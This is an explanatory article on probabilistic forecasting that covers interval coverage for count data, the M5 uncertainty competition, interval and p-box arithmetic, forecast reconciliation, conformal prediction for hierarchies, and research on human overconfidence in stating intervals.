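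### When no interval has exactly 90% coverage

Under the negative binomial, the shop's 5% quantile is 0 and its 95% quantile is 6. The nominal 90% interval, from 0 to 6, covers 96.5% of outcomes. No range of whole numbers covers exactly 90%. The range 0 to 4 covers 89.1%, 0 to 5 covers 93.75%, and any range that leaves out 0 covers at most 75%.

Brehmer and Gneiting give a smaller example in which several intervals are correct. Suppose a count is 0, 1, 2 or 3 with probabilities 0.1, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.1. The CDF stays at 0.1 from 0 until it jumps at 1, so 0 and 1 are both valid 10% quantiles. Likewise, 2 and 3 are both valid 90% quantiles, which gives four equal-tailed 80% intervals.

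| Interval | Coverage | Width | Expected penalty for misses | Expected Winkler score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 80% | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 0 to 2 | 90% | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 to 3 | 90% | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 0 to 3 | 100% | 3 | 0 | 3 |

A project could ask forecasters to state the shortest of these, but the score gives them no reason to comply.

This makes coverage hard to test. A standard test, which Peter Christoffersen proposed in 1998, checks whether the share of outcomes inside the intervals is consistent with the nominal level. Suppose the shop's forecaster knows the true negative binomial distribution and gives 0 to 6 as the 90% interval every day for a year. About 352 of the 365 outcomes will fall inside. With exactly 90% coverage, the expected number would be 328.5, with a standard deviation of 5.7, so the test will almost certainly reject the forecast even though the forecaster used the correct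 distribution.

Testing only whether coverage is *at least* 90% would avoid this, but Brehmer and Gneiting object that such a test could never detect intervals that are too wide. They note that proper scores still compare forecasts of counts fairly.

### The randomised probability integral transform

Analysts can also test the calibration of the whole distribution. For a continuous quantity, they calculate the probability integral transform, F(y), which is the forecast's CDF at the outcome y. If the forecasts are right, these values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so 90% fall between 0.05 and 0.95. Refsgaard's most general repair relies on this property.

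Refsgaard's z-score fails for counts because the CDF jumps. In the shop's negative binomial, F(0) = 0.25 and F(1) = 0.5. No outcome gives a value below 0.25, so the z-score can never be lower than −0.67, even on a day with no sales.

The randomised version replaces F(y) with a random point within the jump at the outcome:

u = F(y − 1) + V × [F(y) − F(y − 1)],

where V is a random number between 0 and 1. On a day without sales, u falls somewhere between 0 and 0.25. On a day with one sale, it falls between 0.25 and 0.5. Each outcome occurs with a probability equal to the length of its own range, so if the forecast is right, u is spread evenly over the whole range from 0 to 1.

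Exactly 90% of the u values should now lie between 0.05 and 0.95. The u value is below 0.05 on a fifth of the days without sales and above 0.95 on just over half of the days with 6 sales. Days with 0 or 6 sales therefore count as partly inside the range and partly outside it, which removes the excess coverage.

Randomisation adds noise, so two analysts can get different results from the same forecasts. They can avoid this by spreading each outcome's weight evenly over its range instead of drawing a random point. Both methods require the CDF on both sides of each jump, which a forecaster who states only "0 to 6" hasn't provided.

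### The M5 uncertainty competition

In 2020, the M5 uncertainty competition tested many of these methods on retail sales. Teams forecast nine quantiles, from 0.5% to 99.5%, for each of 42,840 series of unit sales at Walmart (Makridakis, Spiliotis and colleagues, 2022, *The M5 uncertainty competition*).

De Rezende and colleagues (2021) entered the competition and describe it, along with their method, in *A white-boxed ISSM approach to estimate uncertainty distributions of Walmart sales*. The data covered 3,049 products in ten stores, and the forecasts ran 28 days ahead. The series formed twelve levels, from Walmart's total sales down to single products in single stores. At the lowest level, 73% of the series were intermittent, with many days without sales. The organisers scored teams by pinball loss, scaled to make series comparable and weighted towards products with higher recent dollar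 sales.

*Forecasting with gradient boosted trees* (Lainder and Wolfinger, 2022) describes the winning method, which combined many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before. It forecast the quantiles directly, without a distribution family, and scored 0.154 (lower is better). The runner-up scored 0.159. De Rezende and colleagues used a negative binomial and came sixth out of 909 with 0.162. They updated each product's average as new sales arrived and multiplied it by factors for things such as the weekday and the dates of food-assistance payments.

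At the lowest level, where the counts are smallest, their negative binomial had the best score of any entry and beat ARIMA, a classical method that assumes normal errors, by about 13%. For Walmart's total sales, the margin over ARIMA was 49%. The margin was smaller for single products even though the normal assumption is least realistic there, perhaps because their sales are so hard to predict by any method.

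### Were the benchmarks fair?

Kolassa (2021), in *Commentary on the M5 forecasting competition*, objected that the official benchmarks used normal quantiles, which can be negative or fractional. Kolassa reran the comparison with methods suited to counts. Some fitted a count distribution to a product's entire sales history, and the simplest took the quantiles directly from that history. The table compares these methods with the entry from de Rezende and colleagues.

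| Method | Single products in single stores | Average over all twelve levels |
|---|---|---|
| Quantiles of past sales | 0.312 | 0.443 |
| Quantiles of past sales on the same weekday | 0.310 | 0.428 |
| Poisson | 0.360 | 0.813 |
| Negative binomial (another count family where the variance was too small) | 0.349 | 1.872 |
| Zero-inflated Poisson | 0.327 | 0.798 |
| Zero-inflated negative binomial | 0.312 | 1.236 |
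| De Rezende and colleagues' negative binomial | 0.264 | 0.162 |

Past quantiles did at least as well as every fitted family at the lowest level, and much better on average. Kolassa suspects that numerical problems caused the worst averages but did not investigate them. ARIMA appeared to beat all of Kolassa's methods even for single products, although its quantiles make no sense for counts. Kolassa suggests that following changes in sales over time may matter more than using a distribution for whole numbers. The table supports this, since the negative binomial that followed such changes scored 24% lower at the lowest level than the other one.

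### Count distributions or direct quantiles?

Ziel fitted seven count distributions to the single-product series, using the same linear model of recent sales, weekdays, products and stores for each. Compared with ARIMA, the average pinball loss ranged from 8.4% lower for the negative binomial to 3.9% higher for the double Poisson. Choosing a distribution separately for each of 100 groups of products raised the improvement to 10.5%. The best competition entries, which used far more elaborate models, improved on ARIMA by about 12% at this level.

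The plain Poisson was 8.1% better than ARIMA and almost level with the negative binomial. This is surprising, because Ziel also found that nearly all the series varied more than a Poisson allows and had far more zeros than a fitted Poisson predicted. Part of the explanation may be that Ziel measured this variation over each product's whole history. Suppose a product's daily sales follow a Poisson distribution with a mean of 1 on weekdays and 4 at weekends. Over many weeks, the variance is about twice the mean, but a Poisson is still the correct distribution for each day if the model uses separate means for weekdays and weekends.

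In *Forecasting with trees*, Januschowski, Wang and colleagues (2021) test the effect of changing only the distribution family more cleanly. They ran DeepAR, a neural network that outputs the parameters of a distribution, on the single-product series. Its average loss was 0.440 with the default Student-t distribution, which is continuous and allows negative values, and 0.347 with a negative binomial. Most of the improvement was in the upper quantiles, and at the 99.5% quantile the loss fell from 0.310 to 0.074.

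A different network that forecast quantiles directly scored 0.351, and the competition's winner scored 0.336. An unsuitable continuous family therefore worsened the score by far more than the difference between a count family and direct quantiles. The networks also differed in design, so the small gap between 0.347 and 0.351 is not good evidence for either approach.

Januschowski and colleagues also tried a method that doesn't assume a distribution family. They took the winning point forecasts from M5's separate accuracy competition, grouped past cases with similar forecasts, and used the quantiles of actual sales in each group. These quantiles can't be negative because sales can't be. The method's loss of 0.356 was close to the leading entries' losses at this level.

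Direct quantile forecasts can take much longer to compute than forecasts from a fitted distribution. Long, Bui and colleagues (2023) compared the two in *Scalable Probabilistic Forecasting in Retail with Gradient Boosted Trees*, using data from a large Indonesian online retailer. Direct quantiles had losses 4 to 8% lower than the best negative binomial forecasts on three of four kinds of series, and about the same on the intermittent ones, but training took up to 1,900 times as long. The form of the forecast explains only part of this difference. Direct forecasting requires a separate model for each quantile, but the researchers also trained these models on individual products, while for the distribution methods they forecast groups of products and then divided up the results. They concluded that the extra accuracy didn't justify the extra computation.

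When they applied their methods to the single-product M5 series, the Poisson beat the negative binomial, although the negative binomial had done better on the online retailer's data. They had estimated the negative binomial's variance from more than five years of sales, and they suspect that the older data no longer described current demand. De Rezende and colleagues got the best result at this level with the negative binomial. A family with an extra parameter can fit better, but it can do worse than a simpler one if the forecaster estimates that parameter badly.

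Even when one forecast scores clearly better than another, a shop may order the same amount. Kolassa looked at 929 products at a European retailer and found that stores could order only 18% of them in single units. If a product comes in packs of eight and the shelf is empty, a store manager will order one pack whether the forecast is 4 or 6.

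## Quantities tied to one another by sums and formulas

Forecasters often calculate one quantity from others. Revenue is price times sales, and national demand is the sum of regional demands. If the forecaster has only a range for each input, interval arithmetic gives the range of the result. For example, if x certainly lies between a and b, and y certainly lies between c and d, then x + y certainly lies between a + c and b + d.

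| Result | Lowest value | Highest value |
|---|---|---|
| x + y | a + c | b + d |
| x − y | a − d | b − c |
| x × y | Smallest of ac, ad, bc, bd | Largest of ac, ad, bc, bd |
| x ÷ y (if y cannot be zero) | Smallest of a/c, a/d, b/c, b/d | Largest of a/c, a/d, b/c, b/d |

The lower bound of x − y is the smallest x minus the largest y, and the upper bound is the largest x minus the smallest y. The bounds of xy are the smallest and largest of the four products of the endpoints. All four are needed because multiplying by a negative number reverses order. If x is between −2 and 3 and y is between 4 and 5, the four products are −8, −10, 12 and 15, so xy lies between −10 and 15.

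### A product of two uncertain factors

Ferson (1996), in *What Monte Carlo Methods Cannot Do*, describes an analyst who knows only that A is between 0.2 and 0.4 and that B is between 0.3 and 0.5. Interval arithmetic puts the product AB between 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 and 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. Ferson put the problem to a mailing list of risk analysts, and about two-thirds of the 55 who replied gave this answer. Almost a third wanted a probabilistic method, usually Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws many random values of A and B and multiplies each pair. They drew A and B independently from uniform distributions.

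The simulation gives the same range but concentrates probability in the middle. The middle half of the range, from 0.095 to 0.165, has 70% of the probability, while the top tenth, above 0.186, has 1.3%.

Nothing in the problem justifies this concentration of probability, which comes mostly from assuming that A and B are independent. A very high product requires both factors to be high, and independent factors seldom are. If A and B are still uniform but always rise and fall together, the middle half gets only 49% of the probability and the top tenth gets 8%. The analyst also has no evidence that the inputs are uniform, and a product that always equals 0.2 would fit the stated facts just as well.

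Ferson considers the simulation overconfident for risk analysis, because high values could occur much more often than it implies. The same problem arises when only one factor has an unknown distribution. Suppose A is between 0.2 and 0.3, and B is lognormal with a median of 5 and a standard deviation equal to 20% of its mean. If A is uniform, the chance that AB is below 1 is about 15%. But depending on A's distribution, that chance could be anywhere from 2%, if A is always 0.3, to 50%, if A is always 0.2.

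Anthony O'Hagan, one of the developers of SHELF, objects to this approach in the discussion printed with Ferson and Siegrist's *Verified computation with probabilities*. He argues that the input bounds are almost always arbitrary, and that if analysts set them wide enough to be safe, the results are likely to be hopelessly wide, but if they set them narrower, the results are no longer guaranteed. Ferson replies that many bounds come from real constraints.

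Ferson's reply works for a limit such as the 100% maximum for a share. It works less well for an expert's guess at a maximum, because interval arithmetic treats the guess as certain and nothing in the result shows that it might be wrong.

### Shares that must add up to 1

A constraint can narrow intervals without any assumption about probabilities. Suppose a forecaster is certain that next year coal will supply 0.2 to 0.4 of a country's electricity, gas 0.3 to 0.5 and wind 0.2 to 0.6, and that there are no other sources. Coal and gas together supply at least 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5, so wind can supply at most 0.5.

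In general, a share can be no higher than 1 minus the sum of the others' lower limits, and no lower than 1 minus the sum of their upper limits. The forecaster keeps the tighter of each calculated limit and the corresponding stated one. Here only wind's upper limit changes. If the stated lower limits had added up to more than 1, or the upper limits to less than 1, they would have been contradictory.

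The forecaster still has to keep the constraint alongside the tightened intervals, because shares of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.2 all lie inside them but add up to 0.7 instead of 1.

Tightening is less safe if the three ranges are equal-tailed 90% intervals. Coal then has a 5% chance of falling below 0.2, and gas has a 5% chance of falling below 0.3. Wind can exceed 0.5 only if at least one of these happens, so the chance that it does could be as high as 10%. Cutting wind's upper end from 0.6 to 0.5 could reduce the interval's coverage from 90% to 85%. Clipping negative sales did no harm because negative sales are impossible, but a wind share above 0.5 is only unlikely here.

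Independent normal distributions ignore the constraint altogether. Suppose the forecaster gives coal, gas and wind means of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, with standard deviations of 0.06, 0.06 and 0.09. The means add up to 1, but the total has a standard deviation of

√(0.06² + 0.06² + 0.09²) = 0.124,

so in 42% of random draws it misses 1 by more than 0.1.

The Dirichlet distribution is the usual family for shares. It allows only positive shares that add up to 1, with a density proportional to

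x₁^(α₁ − 1) × x₂^(α₂ − 1) × x₃^(α₃ − 1).

If α₀ is the sum of the three parameters, each share has mean mᵢ = αᵢ/α₀ and variance mᵢ(1 − mᵢ)/(α₀ + 1). The correlation between two shares is

−√[m₁m₂ / ((1 − m₁)(1 − m₂))].

Once the forecaster has chosen the means, the formula fixes every correlation. For coal and gas the correlation is −0.53. A forecaster who expects the coal and gas shares to fall together as wind's share rises would want a positive correlation, but correlations in a Dirichlet are always negative. Only one parameter is left to set the spread, so coal and wind, which have the same mean, must also have the same standard deviation, although the forecaster was less sure about wind.

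The forecaster can instead give the logarithms of two ratios, coal's share to wind's and gas's share to wind's, a joint normal distribution. The shares still add up to 1, and coal and gas can rise and fall together, but the forecaster has to supply more numbers, including a correlation.

### A quantity that appears twice

Interval arithmetic can give needlessly wide answers when a quantity appears more than once in a formula. If x is between 10 and 100, x − x is always zero, but the subtraction rule gives an interval from −90 to 90 because it allows the two appearances of x to take different values.

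The error can grow at every step of a long calculation. Suppose a shop has between 10 and 100 units in stock and sells half of them each week. The stock after one week is x − 0.5x, which the subtraction rule puts between 10 − 50 = −40 and 100 − 5 = 95. The true range is 5 to 50. If the forecaster repeats the calculation for ten weeks, the interval widens from 90 units to about 5,200, while the true range narrows to less than a tenth of a unit.

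The simplest fix is to rewrite the formula so that each quantity appears only once, here by replacing x − 0.5x with 0.5x. Likewise, x/(x + y) equals 1/(1 + y/x) when x is positive. If x is between 10 and 20 and y is between 30 and 60, the first form gives 0.125 to 0.5 and the second gives the exact range, 0.143 to 0.4.

When a formula is hard to rewrite, the forecaster can split the range into pieces, do the calculation on each and combine the results. For example, if x is between 0 and 1, the multiplication rule gives a range of 0 to 1 for x(1 − x), but the true maximum is 0.25. Splitting the range of x into ten equal pieces lowers the upper limit to 0.30, and a hundred pieces lower it to 0.255. The number of calculations grows quickly when several quantities need splitting.

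Affine arithmetic keeps track of where the uncertainty came from. It represents the shop's stock as 55 + 45e, where e is between −1 and 1. Half the stock is 27.5 + 22.5e, and subtracting this from the whole leaves 27.5 + 22.5e, or 5 to 50. The method is exact for sums and differences of this kind but must approximate products.

Repeated quantities also cause problems for p-boxes, as Ferson and Siegrist acknowledge. A Monte Carlo simulation avoids these problems by using the same drawn value everywhere a repeated quantity appears in the formula. But analysts can make a related mistake when they solve a formula backwards. In Ferson's example, cancer risk equals a person's dose of a chemical times its potency for that person. To find potency, an analyst who knows the distributions of risk and dose might draw a value from each independently and divide. But risk depends on dose, so the independent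 draws exaggerate the spread of potency. With one of Ferson's pairs of lognormals, the correct 90% interval for the unknown factor is 1.9 to 3.3, and independent division gives 1.7 to 3.6.

### Long sums and joint coverage

Intervals can also grow too wide when every quantity appears only once. If each of 100 parcels weighs between 0.9 and 1.1 kilograms, the load weighs between 90 and 110 kilograms. If the weights are independent and uniform, the load has about a 95% chance of weighing between 98.9 and 101.1 kilograms. The wide interval allows for every parcel being heavy, which is realistic if one faulty machine filled them all. A forecaster with evidence that the weights are independent can give a narrower range. Without that evidence, weighing the whole load would limit the total directly.

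Two 90% intervals both hold with a probability of at least 80%, because each has a 10% chance of missing and the chance that at least one misses is therefore at most 20%. If the misses are independent, the probability that both hold is 81%.

If two quantities each have the running example's 90% interval of 10 to 100, adding the ends gives 20 to 200 for the total. *Conformalized Interval Arithmetic with Symmetric Calibration* (Luo and Zhou, 2024) points out that such an interval is guaranteed only 80% coverage. Its actual coverage can be much higher. If the two quantities are independent and normally distributed, the interval contains the total 98% of the time, so it is wider than a 90% interval needs to be.

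The Bonferroni correction restores the guarantee by dividing the allowed 10% chance of a miss equally among the quantities. The forecaster uses 95% intervals for two quantities and 99.5% intervals for twenty. This works however the quantities depend on one another, but it makes the intervals wider. For a normal distribution, a 99.5% interval is 71% wider than a 90% interval.

Luo and Zhou instead apply split conformal prediction to the total. In the simplest case, a forecaster has many past groups of cases, such as delivery rounds with several stops. The forecaster adds up the predictions in each group, records how far the sum was from the actual total, and uses these errors to set the interval for a new group. If errors tend to cancel within a group, the interval is narrower. If the groups are exchangeable, the interval has at least the nominal coverage, and the forecaster doesn't have to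 specify how the quantities depend on one another.

Often every group is missing some values. In that case, Luo and Zhou set aside some of the known cases for calibration, so that each case is equally likely to be a calibration case or an unknown one. Within a group, the total error of the calibration cases then has the same distribution as the total error of the unknown cases. Their proof requires groups that don't overlap. If each group overlaps with at most 3% of the others, for example, a 90% guarantee falls to about 87%.

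The method was tested on group averages for bike rentals, violent crime and the use of medical services, and on the total cost of routes through the road networks of Anaheim and Chicago. Its coverage was close to the nominal level, with a small shortfall in Anaheim, where routes overlap more. Intervals that assumed independent normal errors had coverage far below the nominal level. The Bonferroni intervals usually had coverage above it, except in the crime data, where most groups had only one or two unknown cases and the correction was therefore small.

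### When nobody knows the dependence

The 80% figure for two intervals is a case of the Fréchet inequalities. If two events have probabilities p and q, the probability that both happen satisfies

max(0, p + q − 1) ≤ Pr[both] ≤ min(p, q).

Ferson and Siegrist give an example of two events with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.3. If the events are independent, the probability that both happen is 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06. If they never happen together, that probability is 0. If the first happens only when the second does, it is 0.2. Without information about dependence, any value from 0 to 0.2 is possible.

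Ferson and Siegrist give the example of backup generators placed side by side, which a single flood can disable together. Multiplying their separate failure probabilities would make the backup look much safer than it is. Knowing only that the failures tend to occur together would show that the probability of all the generators failing is at least that product, but it wouldn't lower the upper limit on that probability.

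In *SIPTA Summer School*, Ferson (2018) applies the inequalities to an uncontrolled fire, which requires an ignition source, plenty of fuel, late detection and a failure of the suppression system. The analyst has only partial information about the first three probabilities but a precise distribution for the fourth. If the four are independent, the average probability of a fire is between 0.006% and 0.12%. With no assumption about dependence, it is between 0 and 4%, so assuming independence lowers the upper limit by a factor of more than 30.

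P-box methods apply the same reasoning to sums, at every point of the CDF. Ferson and Siegrist add two quantities, X and Y, each uniform between 1 and 25. If X and Y are independent, the chance that their sum is below 10 is about 5%. Without that assumption, it could be anywhere from 0 to one-third.

The upper limit arises because a sum below 10 requires X or Y to be below 5. Each has a chance of (5 − 1)/24, or one-sixth, so the chance that at least one is below 5 can't exceed one-third. The chance of a sum below 10 can come arbitrarily close to this limit if the lowest third of X's values are paired with the lowest third of Y's in reverse order, so that 2 goes with just under 8 and 7 with just under 3. The lower limit occurs if Y always equals 26 − X, because every sum is then 26.

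Many analysts test their results by trying different correlations, but this covers only some kinds of dependence. If X and Y always rise and fall together, the chance of a sum below 10 is one-sixth, half the upper limit. Zero correlation doesn't imply independence. Ferson and Siegrist find that the p-box for uncorrelated X and Y is almost as wide as the one computed without any assumption about dependence.

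These bounds are useful for checking whether a decision relies on the assumption of independence. They are a poor substitute for information about dependence when a forecaster has it, because they allow for very contrived patterns of dependence as fully as ordinary ones.

### Forecasts that must add up

An electricity company may forecast demand for each region and for the whole country. If it makes these forecasts separately, the regional figures usually won't add up to the national one. Forecasters call a set of forecasts coherent if it satisfies constraints like this sum, and they call the adjustment that makes it coherent reconciliation.

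Principato, Amara-Ouali and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Forecasting of Electric Vehicle Charging in a Time-varying Hierarchical Infrastructure*, give an example with three charging stations in one region. The forecasts are 20, 20 and 30 for the stations and 65 for the region, so the station forecasts add up to 5 more than the regional forecast. The simplest method uses least squares to find the closest forecasts that add up. It spreads the gap equally over the four forecasts, subtracting 1.25 from each station and adding 1.25 to the region, so that both totals are 66.25.

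If the second station is closed, its forecast should be zero. The forecasts for the other two stations then add up to 50, which is 15 below the regional forecast. Spreading this gap over the three numbers gives 25 and 35 for the open stations and 60 for the region. The actual values in the example are 26, 32 and 58, so reconciliation improves the regional forecast but makes the third station's forecast slightly worse.

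Whole distributions can also be incoherent. The 2025 paper *Modeling uncertainty in the covariance matrix for probabilistic forecast reconciliation* defines a coherent distribution as one that gives positive probability only to outcomes that satisfy the constraints, and it describes two ways to obtain one. Projection moves the original distribution onto the outcomes that add up, as the least-squares method does for single numbers. Conditioning keeps only the part of the original distribution where the constraints hold.

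Conditioning the three normal distributions for coal, gas and wind on a total of 1 reduces their standard deviations from 0.06, 0.06 and 0.09 to about 0.052, 0.052 and 0.062. Wind's distribution narrows the most because the forecaster knew least about wind. Unlike the Dirichlet, the conditioned distributions allow wind to be more uncertain than coal, though they give a tiny probability to negative shares.

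*Nonlinear Probabilistic Forecast Reconciliation* (2026) extends both methods to constraints that aren't simple sums, such as a rate that must equal one forecast divided by another. *Coherent Hierarchical Forecasting for Proportion and Discrete Time Series* (2026) describes reconciliation as well understood for continuous quantities. Counts and shares need more care. For example, adjusting a count by 1.25 would turn a whole number into a fraction.

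### Conformal intervals for totals and their parts

In *Conformal Prediction for Hierarchical Data* (2024), Principato, Stoltz and colleagues reconcile the point forecasts, then use split conformal prediction to set an interval for each region and for the total. If the errors are independent draws from one distribution, every 90% interval has at least 90% coverage.

A suitable reconciliation also provably makes the intervals narrower overall, or at least no wider, if the errors' joint distribution belongs to a broad symmetric class that includes the normal and the Student-t. The coverage guarantee holds without assuming any distribution family.

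In simulations with 16 to 1,801 series, all the methods achieved the required coverage. A reconciliation that weighted each series by how variable its errors were reduced a combined measure of interval width by 15 to 65%. Also using the correlations between errors gave the narrowest intervals in the four smaller hierarchies but did about as badly as no reconciliation in the two largest. With 1,801 series there are about 1.6 million variances and covariances to estimate, and errors in these estimates can outweigh the benefit of using the correlations.

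The guarantee applies to each series separately and doesn't cover the chance that all the intervals hold on the same day. The endpoints of the intervals also need not add up, even though the point forecasts do. With 1,431 series, a Bonferroni correction would require a coverage level of about 99.993% for each interval to guarantee 90% joint coverage. Split conformal prediction would need more than 14,000 calibration days to produce finite intervals at that level.

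Real series also change over time. In the 2026 paper, Principato and colleagues tested conformal methods on public charging in Scotland, with 1,398 stations, 32 local authorities and a national total. New charging fees had reduced demand, and stations kept opening and closing. The researchers forecast daily demand from February to August 2024 and compared four methods at a nominal level of 90%.

- The basic method used every calibration day.
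- A second method used only days when the station was active.
- A third compared past and new days as if only the stations active on both days existed.
- An adaptive version of the second method widened a station's interval after a miss and narrowed it after a success.

The table shows the share of series whose intervals reached a given coverage on active days.

| Method | Stations with at least 90% | Stations with at least 80% | Local authorities with at least 90% |
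|---|---|---|---|
| All days | 38% | 68% | 52% |
| Active days only | 56% | 94% | 52% |
| Shared pattern of active stations | 74% | 91% | 71% |
| Adaptive | 58% | 98% | 48% |

Even a well-calibrated method would leave many series slightly below 90% by chance, so the 80% column is a better guide to serious failures. The basic method did badly because it correctly predicted zero whenever a station was closed and counted these forecasts as evidence of accuracy. One Glasgow station had been closed for most of the calibration period, and after it reopened, its "90%" intervals contained only 9% of outcomes.

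The shared-pattern method came closest to the target coverage, but its intervals were the widest on average for all four series examined in detail. For Glasgow as a whole, the adaptive method's intervals were at least 20% narrower and still reached 90% coverage. An operator who most wants to avoid poor coverage at any station might prefer the adaptive method, since it left only 2% of stations with coverage below 80%.

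The researchers gave every method advance knowledge of which stations would be active, and they counted a station as inactive on any day with zero demand. A real operator usually knows about a planned closure, but not that an open rural station will have no customers tomorrow.

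## Which form people and models fill in more accurately

Choosing a better distribution family won't fix an interval that is too narrow. People's 90% intervals often contain the true value far less than 90% of the time. Suppose they contain it only 54% of the time, and that errors are normal and centred on the middle of the interval. The interval then extends only 0.74 standard deviations either side of its centre, when a 90% interval should extend 1.645. A normal distribution fitted to it as a 90% interval has less than half the correct standard deviation, and any other distribution fitted to the same endpoints also puts too much probability between them.

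### Producing an interval and judging one

Someone with a complete probability curve in mind could use it to state a 75% interval, or to give the probability of an interval that somebody else chose. Both tasks draw on the same beliefs, but people respond to them very differently.

In *Naïve Sampling and Format Dependence in Subjective Probability Calibration*, Hansson, Juslin and Winman (2003) asked 20 students to produce intervals for the populations of countries drawn at random from a list of 188. Each student gave 40 intervals at each of the 50%, 75% and 100% levels. Another 20 students then saw these intervals and judged how likely each was to contain the true population.

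The students who produced intervals were significantly more overconfident than those who judged them. The judges' probabilities were too high by only about 10 percentage points on average. When the judges then produced their own intervals for the same countries, they became about as overconfident as the first group. Their knowledge of geography hadn't changed, so the difference must have come from what they were asked to do.

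Other experiments found the same gap. *Subjective Probability Intervals* (2004) found in two experiments that overconfidence almost disappeared when people judged the intervals instead of producing them. In *When 90% confidence intervals are 50% certain*, Teigen and Jørgensen (2005) report that people sometimes gave "90%" intervals a probability of 50% or less, and that the share of intervals containing the true value was even lower.

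### Why a small sample makes intervals too narrow

Hansson and colleagues explain the gap with the naïve sampling model. In this model, someone who doesn't know the population of Burma recalls the populations of a few other Asian countries and treats them as representative of the whole continent.

This person judges the interval from 25 to 60 million by reporting the share of recalled countries that fall inside it. If one of four does, the answer is 25%. A share based on four countries is imprecise but about right on average.

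To produce an interval, the person uses the quantiles of the recalled sample. For a 100% interval, that means going from the smallest recalled population to the largest. Suppose the person recalls three countries. Burma is equally likely to rank first, second, third or fourth among the four populations, so it lies between the smallest and largest recalled values only half the time. With n recalled countries, the chance is

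(n − 1)/(n + 1),

which is 60% for four countries and 75% for seven. In a simulation with real population figures, Hansson and colleagues also found that samples of three produced "100%" intervals with about 50% coverage. Conformal prediction uses the same reasoning about ranks, but it allows for the size of the sample and the people in this model don't.

Less extreme intervals also cover too little. A 50% interval based on four recalled values would cover only 39% of a normal population even if its centre were right, because small samples tend to be less spread out than the population. The centre is usually somewhat wrong too, which lowers coverage to 34%.

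The model predicts almost no overconfidence when a different person judges these intervals, because if an interval covers half the countries, about half of the countries the judge recalls will fall inside it. Hansson and colleagues suggest that the 10-point error they observed arose because the two groups tended to recall some of the same countries. If both groups had recalled exactly the same ones, there would have been no gap between producing and judging.

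Hansson, Juslin and Winman tested the model in *Probability Intervals and Sample Constraints* (2004) by teaching 26 people the incomes of 136 invented companies. Half the people went through the list twice and the other half four times. The extra training improved their point estimates but not the calibration of their intervals. The model fitted both groups best with a simulated sample of five companies, perhaps because working memory limits how many examples people can use at once. But the two groups gave intervals of different widths, which the model didn't predict.

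Four experiments by Lindskog, Winman and Juslin (2013) further support the idea that people base each guess on a few values recalled on the spot. Participants sometimes guessed values that they knew, when asked, to be the least probable, which would not make sense if they were consulting an accurate picture of the whole distribution.

Small samples probably explain only part of the overconfidence. Teigen and Jørgensen found that the width of people's intervals hardly changed with the confidence level requested, whereas the sampling model predicts wider intervals at higher levels. The students in the population experiment did widen theirs, however. People may also avoid very wide intervals because they sound uninformative. Researchers who favour this explanation cut measured overconfidence by about 65% by asking for frequencies and paying for accuracy.

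Practice with feedback can also help. *The effects of feedback on judgmental interval predictions* (2004) reports that forecasters started out overconfident and improved significantly once they received feedback, mostly by learning how noisy each series was rather than by making every interval extremely wide. This supports Refsgaard's advice to keep score, though it doesn't show that a normal curve is the best form of forecast to score.

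### Spreading probability over bins

If people judge intervals better than they produce them, a forecaster can build an interval by judging a series of proposed ones. In one method, a computer shows an interval, the forecaster estimates the probability that it contains the true value, and the computer widens or narrows it until the estimate matches the required level. *A simple remedy for overprecision in judgment* (Haran, Moore and Morewedge, 2010) explains that this reduced overconfidence, but people went back to overly narrow intervals when they next had to produce one.

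Haran and colleagues instead divided the whole range of possible answers into bins and asked people for the probability of each, with the total fixed at 100%. They expected this to make people consider extreme values they would otherwise overlook. The table shows how often 90% intervals contained the truth in their three experiments.

| Quantity | People | Stated directly | Calculated from bins |
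|---|---|---|---|
| High temperature in Pittsburgh in a month | 103 | 74% | 88% |
| High temperature in Washington, DC in a month | 116 | 29% | 74% |
| Years when US presidents were first elected | 334 | 54% | 77% |

In the Pittsburgh experiment, everyone used both methods and also stated 5% and 95% quantiles in separate questions. The ranges between these quantiles had 74% coverage, no better than the direct intervals. The bins helped in all three experiments but brought coverage close to 90% only in Pittsburgh.

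The two temperature experiments are weaker evidence than one might expect from the number of participants. Everyone in each experiment forecast the weather in one city at about the same time, so their forecasts tended to be right or wrong together. In Washington, only 24 people stated intervals directly, and 7 of them were right. The bins may also have given people a clue about which temperatures were plausible. The presidents experiment avoids most of these problems because it covered 16 presidents and every participant knew that the answers lay between 1900 and 1999.

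Haran and colleagues turned bins into a 90% interval by starting with the most probable bin, adding its neighbours until the total was near 90%, and taking a fraction of the next bin to make up the difference. Suppose someone gives a 60% chance that a president was first elected in the 1940s and a 40% chance that it was in the 1950s. The interval includes all of the 1940s and three-quarters of the 1950s, so it is 17.5 years wide.

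If the same person feels obliged to put something in the other bins and gives 5% to each of the 1920s, 1930s, 1960s and 1970s, the 1940s and 1950s fall to 48% and 32%. Reaching 90% then takes two more whole decades, so the interval grows to 40 years. This is more than twice as wide as before, even though the person may not believe any of the added probabilities.

### Wider intervals without less confidence

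Hu and Simmons (2023), in *Does Constructing a Belief Distribution Truly Reduce Overconfidence?*, suspected that some of the improvement arose this way. In ten preregistered studies, people predicted sports results or other participants' preferences, and some also filled in bins. Everyone then answered the same question about their confidence, such as how likely their prediction was to be within 5 points of the truth.

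Bins again produced wider 90% intervals than direct questions in most of the studies that compared them. But filling in the bins usually made people more confident in their predictions. In one study, 583 American football fans predicted how many points a team would score. Their predictions were within 5 points of the actual score 38% of the time, but on average they put the chance of being that close at 60%. Those who had filled in bins gave a probability about 4 percentage points higher than those who had only made a prediction. In two basketball studies, with 1,105 and 946 participants, the increase was about 5 percentage points. One study of preferences found no effect.

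In the basketball studies, confidence rose when people assigned probabilities. People who only ticked the ranges that might contain the answer were not significantly more confident than those who did neither task, so considering all the possible outcomes didn't seem to cause the increase. Hu and Simmons think confidence rises because people put most of the probability near their own prediction, and seeing it there reassures them.

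Some participants ticked the possible ranges first and filled in the bins afterwards. More than 60% of them gave some probability to ranges they hadn't ticked. This fits the explanation that bins make people add probabilities they don't believe.

In the presidents experiment, people who had already used bins gave direct intervals 20.8 years wide on average, compared with 15.6 years for people who hadn't. Haran and colleagues took this as a sign that using bins had changed how people thought. Hu and Simmons ran what they consider a cleaner test and didn't replicate this result either.

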